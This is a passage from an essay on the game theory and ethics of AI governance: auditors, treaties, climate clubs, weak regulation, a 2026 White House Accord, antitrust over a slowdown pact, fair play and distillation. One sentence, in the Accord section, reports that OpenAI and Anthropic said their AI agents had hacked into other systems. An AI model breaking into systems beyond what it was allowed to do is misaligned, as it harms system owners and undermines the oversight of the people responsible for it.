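Who pays inspectors also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually above it. In the experiment, some factories were instead given randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, and other inspectors sometimes rechecked their readings. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and their factories polluted less.

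A public regulator also needs a reason to do its job. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which obeying the rules costs a developer 0.5, and a developer caught breaking them loses 1.5. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, and punishing an offender costs it another 0.5. If the regulator's income is the same whether or not it enforces the rules, it won't enforce them.

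Suppose the government pays the regulator 3 for every offender it catches. In equilibrium, the regulator checks a third of the time and a fifth of developers break the rules. A bounty reduces cheating but can't end it, because if all developers obeyed, the regulator would earn no bounties and would stop checking, and developers would then stop obeying.

Full compliance is possible without a bounty if users can see whether the regulator does its job and refuse to use AI when it doesn't. In the model, the regulator's income comes from people adopting AI, for example through a sales tax, so it ends up with 3.5 if it enforces the rules and nothing if it neglects them. This works only if enforcement is fairly cheap and users can judge a regulator better than they can judge a neural network. Buscemi and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all the roles. Making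 trust conditional on the regulator's reputation helped with GPT-4o, but trust stayed low with Mistral Large, so the experiment is a poor guide to how people would behave.

### Treaties that members gain by keeping

No regulator can force countries to keep a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if each member does better by staying in it. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) works out what such treaties can achieve.

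Suppose there are ten countries, and each unit of restraint by any one of them is worth 1 to every country. A country that supplies *x* units loses *x*² ÷ 2. A country acting alone supplies 1 unit. In a treaty with *k* members, each member counts the benefit to all *k* of them and supplies *k* units. If a member leaves, the remaining members each supply *k* − 1 units.

| Members | Payoff for each member | Payoff for a member that leaves |
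|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

The largest stable treaty has three members, whether there are ten countries or a hundred. With ten countries, it raises their total payoff from 95 to 143, while full cooperation would raise it to 500.

A country that leaves the ten-member treaty is tempted by the savings and faces only a mild response, because the other nine cut their restraint from 10 units to 9. A harsher response would also hurt the nine, so a threat to impose it is hard to believe. Barrett found that larger treaties could last under other assumptions about costs and benefits, but mainly when they added little to what countries would have done anyway.

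Treaties can do better if they change the consequences of leaving. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, banned members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members. Members also set up a fund to cover poorer countries' costs. Barrett later argued that the trade ban was an important reason almost every country joined.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. Losing that access could be the penalty for leaving, if the other members were willing to impose it. A limit of three members is also less discouraging for AI than for the climate, since very few countries can build frontier systems.

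Members could pay for verification through compulsory contributions, as members of the International Atomic Energy Agency do for inspections of nuclear sites. If some refused to contribute, a country that feared the danger enough might pay for most of the inspections itself. Persuading the others to admit its inspectors would be harder.

### Clubs that shut outsiders out

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a more general penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would adopt a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on all imports from countries outside it. Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of the world divided into 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, no club that made large cuts in emissions could last. A tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region when the carbon price was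 $25, but at $100 even a 10% tariff left many regions outside, because joining would have cost them more than the tariff did.

In the ten-country treaty, a country that left would gain 31.5, so the penalty for leaving must be larger than that to keep it in. If each of the nine remaining members could impose a loss of 4 by shutting it out, the total loss would be 36 and the country would stay. If each could impose a loss of only 3, the total would be 27 and it would leave.

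A tariff may cost the members little to impose, since it brings in revenue, so they are less tempted to leave the punishing to others. The country they punish may retaliate, though. An AI club would more likely withhold advanced chips, which only a few companies in a few countries know how to make. Those companies would lose sales, so each member would prefer that the others refuse the customer, which is second-order free riding again. The penalty would also weaken as outsiders learned to make their own chips.

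Countries have already formed a group around the AI supply chain. The *Pax Silica Declaration* describes reliable supply chains as indispensable to its signatories' economic security. The group's purpose is economic, not to limit dangerous development, but such a group might control much of what a safety club would need to withhold. The club could make buyers pay for verification as a condition of sale, for example by fitting chips with a way to confirm their location. The companies that want the chips would then bear the cost, rather than whichever member cares most about safety.

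### How a weak rule can reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a rule may do no good even if people obey it, although all these arrangements assume that it does. In the paper's model, a provider builds a general AI model and makes it safe up to some level. A specialist, such as a medical software company, then adapts the AI model and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

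In convenient units, each point of safety brings in revenue of 1, and adding *x* points costs whoever adds them *x*² ÷ 100. Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally. With no rules, each adds 25 points, so the product reaches 50. Each company receives 25 and spends 6.25, leaving it with 18.75.

Now suppose the government requires the specialist's product to reach 49. The product is already safer than that, but the provider can now do no safety work, because the specialist will have to do all 49 points or give up the business. The provider keeps its 24.5 of revenue and spends nothing. The specialist spends about 24 to earn 24.5, so it barely gains by continuing, and the product is slightly less safe than before.

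Without the rule, the provider couldn't get away with this. If it did nothing, the specialist would still add only 25 points, and the provider's share of the revenue would fall to 12.5. The formulas of Laufer and colleagues give these results:

| Minimum standard | Final safety | Provider's gain | Specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Specialist: 38 | 38 | 19 | 4.6 |
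| Specialist: 49 | 49 | 24.5 | 0.5 |
| Provider: 50 | 75 | 12.5 | 31.25 |
| Provider: 50, specialist: 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

Any standard for the specialist between 37.5 and 50 lowers safety to the level the law requires. A standard below 37.5 has no effect, and one moderately above 50 raises safety but lets the provider take nearly all the profit. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in games of this form with one specialist, some weak standard always lowers safety as long as both companies get a share of the revenue.

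The last row gives the safest product, and both companies do better in it than with no rules. They cannot achieve this just by promising it, because once the provider had done its 50 points, the specialist would gain by adding only 25. Both would be willing to pay for a law that forced them to keep their word, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

In the model, customers pay for safety, nobody else gets hurt, and the penalties are strict enough that no company breaks the rules. Like Tsoy's model of a similar supply chain, it applies best to ordinary defects. But there still seems to be a risk that a duty on one company will relieve another of work it was already doing.

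### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company is to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats
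- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to try to keep their AI from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported that their AI agents had done so. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

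The accord has no penalties, and the companies do not have to publish the audits, so a company that ignored a bad audit would mainly risk its reputation, and only if somebody revealed the result. Three of the four layers are part of the company. If the company also chooses and pays the auditor, the fourth layer has the weakness that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. Trump said he was considering a board of ten people to police AI safety, which could help if it had its own money and powers.

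Laufer and colleagues' model gives no reason to expect the accord to backfire, because the accord puts its duties on the companies that build general models and not on specialists alone. But the fourth row of the table shows that, in the model, a provider that meets a high standard by itself gains less than it would with no rules, so without a penalty it has a reason to do less.

The accord also does not limit speed. Gan's calculations for a higher safety budget showed that racing labs may use part of any extra safety to go faster. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but Gan points out that this would still leave each company free to choose its own pace.

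### The law that Amodei proposed

Amodei's essay announcing Anthropic's delay also outlines a law that would go further. It would require risk assessments and outside tests, and place evaluators with employee-like access inside frontier developers. The government could block risky training. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

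This would supply both things the accord lacks, since a law can carry penalties and the wait limits speed. But the wait may be too short. Four waits of 90 days add up to about a year, and in Gan's main example a rule that delays the finish by a year lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 47%. The wait would also give evaluators time to find problems, which the 47% figure does not take into account.

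American states could pass stricter laws of their own in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had obeyed the new law. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both points. Liability gives victims a reason to do some of the enforcement themselves, because they can recover damages. It does less to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company owns, which is one reason to have inspectors as well.

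Taxpayers would presumably pay for the regulator, and developers for much of the testing. This seems reasonable because the public gets most of the protection and developers create the risk. Foreign companies would gain from American restraint without being bound by the law. Amodei's answer is partly to hold China back by other means. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills for this purpose, including one on chip security. These measures resemble the sanctions a club would use, except that China is not being offered membership.

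### Whether the rules protect large companies

An audit that costs $20 million a year is 0.04% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. Large companies might therefore welcome costly rules if their smaller rivals would have to spend a larger share of revenue to comply. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

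How governments write the rules can add to the suspicion. In August 2026, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies at the White House to discuss a voluntary framework for frontier models. Smaller laboratories were unhappy that the rulebook stayed private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

One reply is that a law can exempt companies that don't train frontier models and charge the rest in proportion to their computing power. Another is that a speed limit holds back the leading companies and gives others time to catch up. The second reply holds for rivals slightly behind, but less so for a newcomer with a better method, which would reach the same limit just as it was about to overtake the leaders.

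The fact that a company would profit from a rule also proves little, because in the last row of Laufer and colleagues' table, both companies gain and the product is twice as safe. A better test is whether the companies would still want the rule if it left newcomers free to enter and put most of the cost on the largest developers.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Companies could try to agree among themselves instead of relying on a law, but agreements between competitors can be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids those that restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, four consumers who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) under that section. They argue that an agreement to improve AI more slowly makes their subscriptions worth less.

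The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint treats Amodei's September essay as an offer and other executives' replies as acceptance, making the deal one that was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

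The companies could answer that each only stated its own view. American law does not forbid rivals from acting alike if they have not agreed to do so. But public statements are useful in an assurance game because they let each company count on the others, and that reliance also makes the statements look like an agreement.

The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own for safety. They object to replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). If they are right, a company may pause alone, when pausing costs it most, but may not agree with its rivals to pause together. An assurance contract to pause, signed only by competitors, would be an obvious target for the same kind of lawsuit.

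There are good reasons for the law's suspicion. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar defence from a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that an industry may not decide for itself that competition is harmful. Critics see the same danger in AI companies' request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse".

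Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed such an exemption but thought that official guidance would help. Companies can already ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, for an opinion on a specific plan. One expert recalled a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that suppressed competition. Another doubted that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety against harm to competition, and a third preferred that the government regulate AI in advance.

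An agreement that limited only research would be easier to defend than a broader one, and Gan suggests treating such limits differently from agreements about prices or output. A cartel raises prices by selling less. Developers that limited only their research could use the freed computing power to serve more customers with their existing models, and could still compete on price. But customers would wait longer for better models, and Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it cannot show whether customers would gain or lose overall.

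A law requiring companies to slow down would avoid most of this difficulty. American courts have long allowed rivals to lobby together for legislation, and companies that obey such a law are not conspiring. But passing a law takes time, and Altman had already said that OpenAI did not intend to wait.

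## When benefiting without contributing is unfair

A penalty can give a free rider a reason to contribute, but neither the penalty nor game theory shows that free riding was wrong. In the four-developer game, the payoffs explain why a developer is tempted to keep its 10, but they leave open whether keeping it would mean treating the other three badly.

Benefiting without contributing isn't always unfair. Suppose five bakeries agree to double the price of bread, and one quietly keeps selling at the old price. It profits from the others' restraint, so an economist could call it a free rider, but few people would call it unfair. Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, mentions cartels as the usual example of why free riding in the economist's sense need not be unfair.

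In other cases, free riding seems wrong even though it is hard to find anyone it hurts. Cullity's main example is a passenger who rides without a ticket in a town where everyone is trusted to buy one for public transport. If there are seats to spare, the ride takes nothing from the other passengers. Each fare dodger may slightly raise the expected burden on those who pay, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in a large group this expected harm is very small, and that most innocent actions carry some too. The more common explanation is that the passenger is being unfair, by taking a privilege that exists only because others don't take it.

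A complaint about free riding makes sense only if somebody is contributing. If every developer races, none takes advantage of another's restraint, so they could cause a catastrophe without having treated one another unfairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this possibility for shared goods in general, but adds that later generations could still complain if earlier ones used up more than their share. People the developers endangered could also complain.

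### The principle of fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the first concise statement of the idea in 1955, and the political philosopher John Rawls developed it in 1964. Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, examines both versions. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some people run a scheme together that benefits them all.
2. They bear its burdens, by giving up money, effort or some of their freedom.
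3. Another person receives the benefits and could go on receiving them without contributing.
4. So that person owes it to the others to do a fair share.

In Hart's words, those who have accepted the restrictions have "a right to a similar submission" from those who have benefited. Because this duty does not depend on a promise, the principle is attractive as an explanation of why people should obey the law. Few citizens have agreed to obey it, but nearly all benefit when others do.

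Rawls added that the scheme must be just, that it must need nearly everyone's cooperation, and that the person must have accepted its benefits. Simmons keeps only the condition about acceptance, so a scheme need not depend on nearly everyone. If a town forbids people to water their lawns in the evening, the water pressure might hold up even if half of them did. A resident who waters anyway then takes nothing from the neighbours, but Simmons still considers it unfair because they are holding back in good faith. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse itself from a joint slowdown by showing that one more fast company would make no difference.

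Simmons suggests replacing the condition about justice with the idea that what people owe should depend on what they get. Someone who accepts a small share of the benefits owes a small share of the burdens, even if the scheme as a whole divides them unfairly.

### Nozick's objection

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a neighbourhood of 365 adults. Some of them find a public address system and decide to entertain everyone with it. They draw up a list that gives each person one day a year to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. One resident has sometimes opened a window to listen, and after 138 days that resident's turn comes.

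Nozick thinks the resident may refuse, because a year of broadcasts may be worth less to someone than the day they would give up to help run them. Yet the neighbours run a joint scheme, they have given up their own days for it, and the resident has benefited. If Nozick is right, all the premises can be true of a person who still owes nothing.

The example reflects a more general objection, that people cannot create a debt by giving others something and then demanding payment. In AI safety, a laboratory might publish a test for dangerous abilities, then bill every company whose products had become safer because of it. Perhaps the companies should support such work, but they would hardly owe whatever the laboratory chose to charge.

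Simmons answers part of the objection by pointing out that a fair share need not be equal. Someone who enjoys the broadcasts only a little might owe an hour instead of a day. But the neighbours also built their scheme around a resident who could avoid the broadcasts only by staying indoors with the windows shut. Defenders of the principle therefore have to say when people owe something for benefits they can't easily avoid.

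### Benefits that people cannot avoid

Simmons answers that they seldom do. In one of his examples, a neighbourhood votes to dig a well. Jones angrily refuses to take part, then takes water home from the well every night. He never consented, but he went out of his way to get the benefit, so he owes a share of the cost.

Clean air and national defence are different, because people receive them whether they try to or not. Simmons argues that someone can accept such a benefit only by taking it willingly, knowing that others provide it, and thinking it worth the burden of contributing. A tenant called Willie enjoys his neighbours' gardening but would rather live among weeds than give up his weekends to help. On this view he owes them nothing, and neither does a salesman who works in the same streets all day. Simmons accepts that the principle then hardly applies to most of what governments provide.

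It also makes the duty rather easy to escape. Klosko observes in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* that people usually give up nothing by rejecting a benefit they will receive anyway. A patient who refuses a kidney transplant normally goes without the kidney, so there is good reason to believe she means it, whereas someone who refuses national defence is still defended. Klosko therefore asks how people would manage if refusing meant going without. A sincere pacifist may have an answer, but someone who has none probably wants the benefit without contributing to it.

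On Klosko's version, people can owe a share even for benefits they never sought. The benefits must be worth the burden to the recipient and indispensable to a satisfactory life, and the scheme must divide benefits and burdens fairly. Physical security is indispensable, unlike Nozick's broadcasts. Protection from an AI catastrophe would presumably count as physical security for anyone who thinks the danger is real. People who doubt the danger will not agree that they are benefiting, and a principle of fairness cannot settle that disagreement.

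Cullity thinks free riding can be unfair even when the benefit isn't indispensable. He compares two people who refuse to pay for something they didn't ask for. In one case, elves expertly repair the shoes a man left outside his door and send him a reasonable bill. In the other, the fishermen on a polluted lake agree to stop polluting it and to pay for cleaning it up, but one refuses, saying he never asked for cleaner water. Cullity thinks the owner of the shoes owes nothing but the fisherman is being unfair.

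The difference lies in what would happen if people had to honour all similar demands. If everyone had to pay for any unrequested service that was worth its price, business would become chaotic and nearly everybody would be worse off, whereas people who depend on a shared resource would gain if they all had to do a fair share to preserve it. Cullity adds that refusing to contribute is unfair only if the scheme would leave the person better off even after contributing and the refusal is not a legitimate moral protest.

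According to Cullity, the fisherman is at fault because he makes a special case of himself, depending on others to pay for something worth paying for while exempting himself. Followers of Nozick would say that the fare dodger is worse than the fisherman because he deliberately takes his benefit. Cullity replies that paying passengers deliberately take the same benefit and do nothing wrong. A passenger who boards meaning to pay, finds no conductor and decides to keep the money is also unfair in the same way, even though he didn't plan it. An opponent could still hold that taking and not paying are wrong only in combination, but would then have to explain why taking matters so much.

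### Free riding and foul dealing

The fare dodger and the fisherman leave the others better off than if nobody had cooperated. Pettit's *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory* contrasts this kind of free riding with "foul dealing", where a single defector leaves those who cooperate worse off than if nobody had. Pettit's example is a violent community whose members agree to destroy their weapons. A member who secretly keeps a weapon enjoys the peace without contributing to it, and the others are also now at that member's mercy.

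Earlier examples include both kinds of conduct. The last column below gives the payoff of someone who goes on cooperating after one player defects.

| Game | Everyone cooperates | Nobody cooperates | One player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers and a shared pot | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Ten-country treaty | 50 | 9.5 | 41.5 |
| Two developers choosing monthly | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two countries, shared cost of 10 | 60 | 50 | 26 |

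In the examples of the pot and the treaty, those who still cooperate when someone defects get more than they would if nobody cooperated, so the defector is a free rider. In the games between two developers or two countries, the one who still cooperates gets less than if neither did, so the defector is a foul dealer. Pettit points out that this is true of every two-player prisoner's dilemma.

The difference affects which threats are credible. If the nine countries abandoned their treaty to punish the one that left, each would fall from 41.5 to 9.5, so the deserter has little reason to expect them to do it. A developer whose rival is racing goes from 0 to 1 by racing too, so its threat to do so is credible. A pact between two AI developers may therefore be easier to sustain without outside enforcement than a climate treaty, provided each can see what the other is doing.

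The victims of a foul dealer also have a more serious moral complaint, because their cooperation has left them worse off. But causing someone a loss is not always wrong. A new shop may ruin the one across the street without treating its owner unfairly. Foul dealing seems wrong mainly when the victims held back because they could reasonably count on the other party to do the same.

### Three cases in AI

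Assume for now that a cooperative scheme exists and asks for a contribution. The different versions of the principle then give these answers:

| What creates the duty | A company that uses unpaid maintainers' code | A developer that speeds up while others hold back | A latecomer asked for equal restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving benefits (Hart) | It should contribute | It should hold back | It should hold back as others do |
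| Accepting benefits (Simmons) | It should contribute | It should hold back only if it thinks joint restraint is worth the price | It owes a share in proportion to its benefits, if it accepts them |
| Receiving indispensable benefits (Klosko) | It should contribute | It should hold back, unless it could manage if everyone raced | It owes a fair share, which may not be an equal one |
| Claiming a privilege (Cullity) | It should contribute | It should hold back if joint restraint leaves it better off | It may refuse an unfair share in protest |

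Under all the versions, the company accepted the benefit, since it chose to download the code, much as Jones went to the well. But it is unclear whether there is a scheme. Most open-source licences let anyone use the code for free, so a company that pays nothing is doing what the maintainers said it could, and getting rich doesn't oblige it to pay. Some projects, however, ask large users for money or staff, and a company that makes millions from the code and ignores a request it knew about from the start looks like a free rider. Maintainers who ask only after the company has built its product on their code are more like the elves.

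Some licences, such as the GNU General Public License, require anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to make the modified source code available on the same terms. A company that distributes a modified version but keeps its changes secret breaks the terms on which others shared their work, which is close to riding without a ticket.

The case of the developer that speeds up also lacks a scheme. By early December 2026, several heads of AI companies had called for a slower pace, but they had not publicly agreed on how much each company should hold back. A rival that kept training was perhaps reckless, but it was hardly betraying anyone.

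If most frontier developers agreed to slow down, the versions would lead to different judgments about a company that never signed. Simmons would excuse the company if it honestly thought joint restraint was not worth what it would have to give up. Klosko would ask how well it would do if everyone else raced too. In the monthly game, it would get 1 instead of the 3 it gets when both sides hold back, so it has good reason to want restraint, at least from its rivals. On Cullity's view, racing would be unfair because the company gains 2 from joint restraint even after doing its part.

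This changes if the developers see little danger to themselves. In the race model of Han and colleagues, two developers that each face a 20% risk of losing everything do better if both are unsafe than if both are safe. Neither then owes the other restraint as a matter of fair play. Both could still owe restraint to the public, but the principle of fair play does not cover that duty because the public is not a member of their scheme.

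A company might also break a pact because it believes the pact is a cartel. Cullity's condition about protest is narrow. He writes that even gangsters can free ride on their own extortion racket, so a bad scheme doesn't excuse a member who cheats on it for gain. A company could claim to be protesting if it resumed training openly and said that the pact was hurting customers, but not if it trained in secret.

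None of this shows that others may use force against the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a village that builds a fence to keep out tigers. A villager who won't help may be acting unreasonably, but perhaps the others should just build the fence and think badly of him. To justify forcing him to help, they would also need to show that the fence was important enough and that they were unlikely to get it voluntarily.

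Cullity argues that even then, the wronged parties should leave enforcement to the police, because nearly everyone would be worse off if everyone with a grievance could enforce it themselves. Countries have no police above them, so a government that sanctions another for racing acts as both the injured party and the judge. This is a reason to prefer penalties that several countries have agreed on in advance.

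### What latecomers owe

Suppose three countries would gain 60, 30 and 10 a year from a joint limit on AI, and that inspections cost 30. If they split the cost equally, each pays 10, and the country that gains least has no net gain. If they pay in proportion to their gains, as Simmons suggests, they pay 18, 9 and 3, and all three gain more than they pay.

However, requiring countries to contribute in proportion to what they gain does not always favour a country that developed late. A catastrophe could kill people in poor countries as easily as in rich ones, so a poor country with many people may gain as much from the limit as anyone. It may have a better case for contributing less if it points to how other countries got ahead.

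In climate negotiations, this argument is strong because the air can absorb only so much carbon, and countries that industrialised early used up room that others now need. It is less clear that early AI development used anything up. A model an American company trained in 2023 did not reduce the room for an Indian model in 2026, and the leaders' published research has made it easier for others to follow. The leaders may have taken up scarce chips and electricity, but people can make more of both.

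A limit can still be unfair to latecomers. If a rule stopped all training tomorrow, the leader would keep an advantage that it built when nobody was asking it to hold back. A common ceiling would be fairer, because a country below it could continue training until it caught up. This might not add much danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a country that stays behind the leader adds none, but in reality it would add some, because criminals could steal or misuse its models too.

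If a ceiling is impractical, the leaders could compensate latecomers, as richer countries did under the Montreal Protocol. A fair objection to an equal share justifies a smaller contribution, but it doesn't justify contributing nothing. What a country owes also depends on whether it is part of the scheme. If others have shut a government out of the chip trade and nobody has offered it membership, it can reasonably deny that it owes them fair play, although it would still have a duty not to endanger people.

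### Learning from a rival's model

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies had broken the developers' terms of use and had gone through resellers known as "transfer stations" to avoid restrictions on where people may use the models. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government likely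 knew about it. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the advisory also lists which American models each company targeted.

Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to a Reuters report that November. The NSA, CISA and FBI also call it "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research". The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether these companies were entitled to use it on these models.

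They also disagree about how much distillation helps. Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) better fits the second view. It considers companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power and guesses that distillation lets them do several times as much with it, but probably not ten times as much. If they could do four times as much, for example, they would still be behind by a factor of 2.5.

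Epoch AI describes this evidence, from April 2026, as patchy. The savings were enormous on a mathematics test and much smaller on a science test. Distillation also works less well when the student model is small. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 80% on a mathematics contest, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 73% and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Getting enough text was probably not an obstacle. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

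Whether distillation is unfair depends partly on what the American companies offered. They sold access to their models on terms that restrict using the models' answers to build competing models, and they did not offer access everywhere. If the accusations are true, the Chinese companies knew about these restrictions and worked hard to get around them. In that case, they certainly accepted the benefit in Simmons's sense, and they were closer to Jones at the well than to the resident who overheard the broadcasts.

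It is harder to say that the companies used anything up. Claude works as well after answering a million questions as before. Answering them takes computing power, but the companies paid for at least some of it. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that teams of developers shared premium subscriptions to save money, so the payments may not have covered the cost.

The American companies may also lose sales to the distilled models. Suppose training a model costs 100 and would bring in 150. If copying cuts the revenue to 120, the developer still gains 20, and the copier is a free rider. If copying cuts it to 80, the developer would have done better not to train the model, and the copier is more like a foul dealer. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that free riding is the more likely case, because distillation mainly helps companies catch up and doesn't by itself let them overtake the leader. However, the estimate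 doesn't measure lost sales.

The main weakness in the charge of free riding is that there was no cooperative scheme. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google built and sold competing products. They did not share the cost of a common model and ask the Chinese companies to pay their part. So the principle of Hart and Rawls does not apply, and the better complaint is that the Chinese companies broke the terms of a sale and hid who they were.

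Cullity's version could still apply, because it covers ordinary conventions such as paying the advertised price, and the terms of use are arguably part of the price. But his test also requires considering what would happen if people had to honour all similar demands. If every seller could forbid customers to use what they learned from a product to make a better one, rivals could no longer learn from taking apart one another's cars and phones, and most buyers would probably be worse off. A narrower rule against copying a model's answers in bulk would do less damage, and it would protect the reward for building the model.

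The American companies have themselves been accused of training their models on other people's work without asking. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in 2023. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge in that case had ruled that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

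This doesn't excuse the Chinese companies. Authors whose work went into American models gain nothing when another company copies those models, and the Chinese companies presumably trained on much of the same text. But the countercharge weakens a complaint based on fairness, because a company that claims the freedom to learn from everyone's writing while forbidding others to learn from its model's answers seems to want a privilege for itself.

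The company could point out that its customers agreed to its terms, while a person who reads a public web page has often agreed to nothing. A distilled model also competes directly with the original, while a model trained on novels seldom replaces them. These differences are real but have exceptions, since some websites forbid scraping and AI competes with some of the translators and journalists whose work it learned from.

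The loose practice of publishing AI research and models for others to build on looks like a cooperative scheme. Chinese companies have contributed a good deal to it, and DeepSeek, for example, released R1 for anyone to download. Epoch AI notes that large laboratories can copy smaller ones too, especially when the smaller ones publish their models. An American company that studies this work and keeps its own methods secret also benefits from what others share. This is probably not unfair either, because the practice doesn't oblige anyone to publish, but it's harder to say which side is the free rider when both benefit.

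## What the models leave out of the ethics of advanced AI

The principle of fair play covers what the members of a scheme owe one another. Advanced AI could help or harm billions of people who belong to no such scheme, and most of the game models, including Gan's, leave them out too.

### People outside the game

In game theory, to "cooperate" is to do what suits the players jointly, which is not always admirable. The two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate by staying silent, but if they are guilty, everyone else should want them to confess. Competition authorities deliberately use this logic against cartels. In many countries, the first member to confess can escape the punishment the others face, which gives each member a reason to betray the rest.

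AI developers could also cooperate against the public. Suppose two companies find the same dangerous flaw in their models. If both keep quiet, each gets 3. If one reveals the flaw and fixes its own model first, it wins customers and gets 5, while the other gets 0. If both reveal it, each gets 1. The two developers who chose every month whether to race had the same payoffs, so a cover-up and a safety agreement can look identical in a table of the companies' payoffs.

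A modeller can answer by adding the public's losses. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster hurts a firm only by ending its profits, and a footnote says that restraint would be easier to support if firms counted any of the losses to society. A small extension of the model shows how much easier. It uses the same growth rates as before, with safety work keeping up at half speed, future profits discounted at 30% a year, and a 5% chance of disaster each year that AI is ahead of safety. Racing together is then worth 10 times a firm's first-year profit, while keeping to the safe pace is worth only 5.7 times.

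The chance of disaster in that race, discounted at the same rate, is one in seven. Both firms would prefer the safe pace if each also counted the harm to the public, and that harm was more than 30 times its own first-year profit. For a firm that earns $10 billion a year, the threshold is $300 billion, while a bad pandemic costs trillions.

Adding up everyone's gains and losses is a moral choice. Suppose that releasing a model a year early would save a million lives through better medicine, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths is 800,000, so releasing early comes out ahead in the sum. At a chance of 1 in 8,000, the expected deaths would equal the lives saved, and nobody can measure the difference between those two chances.

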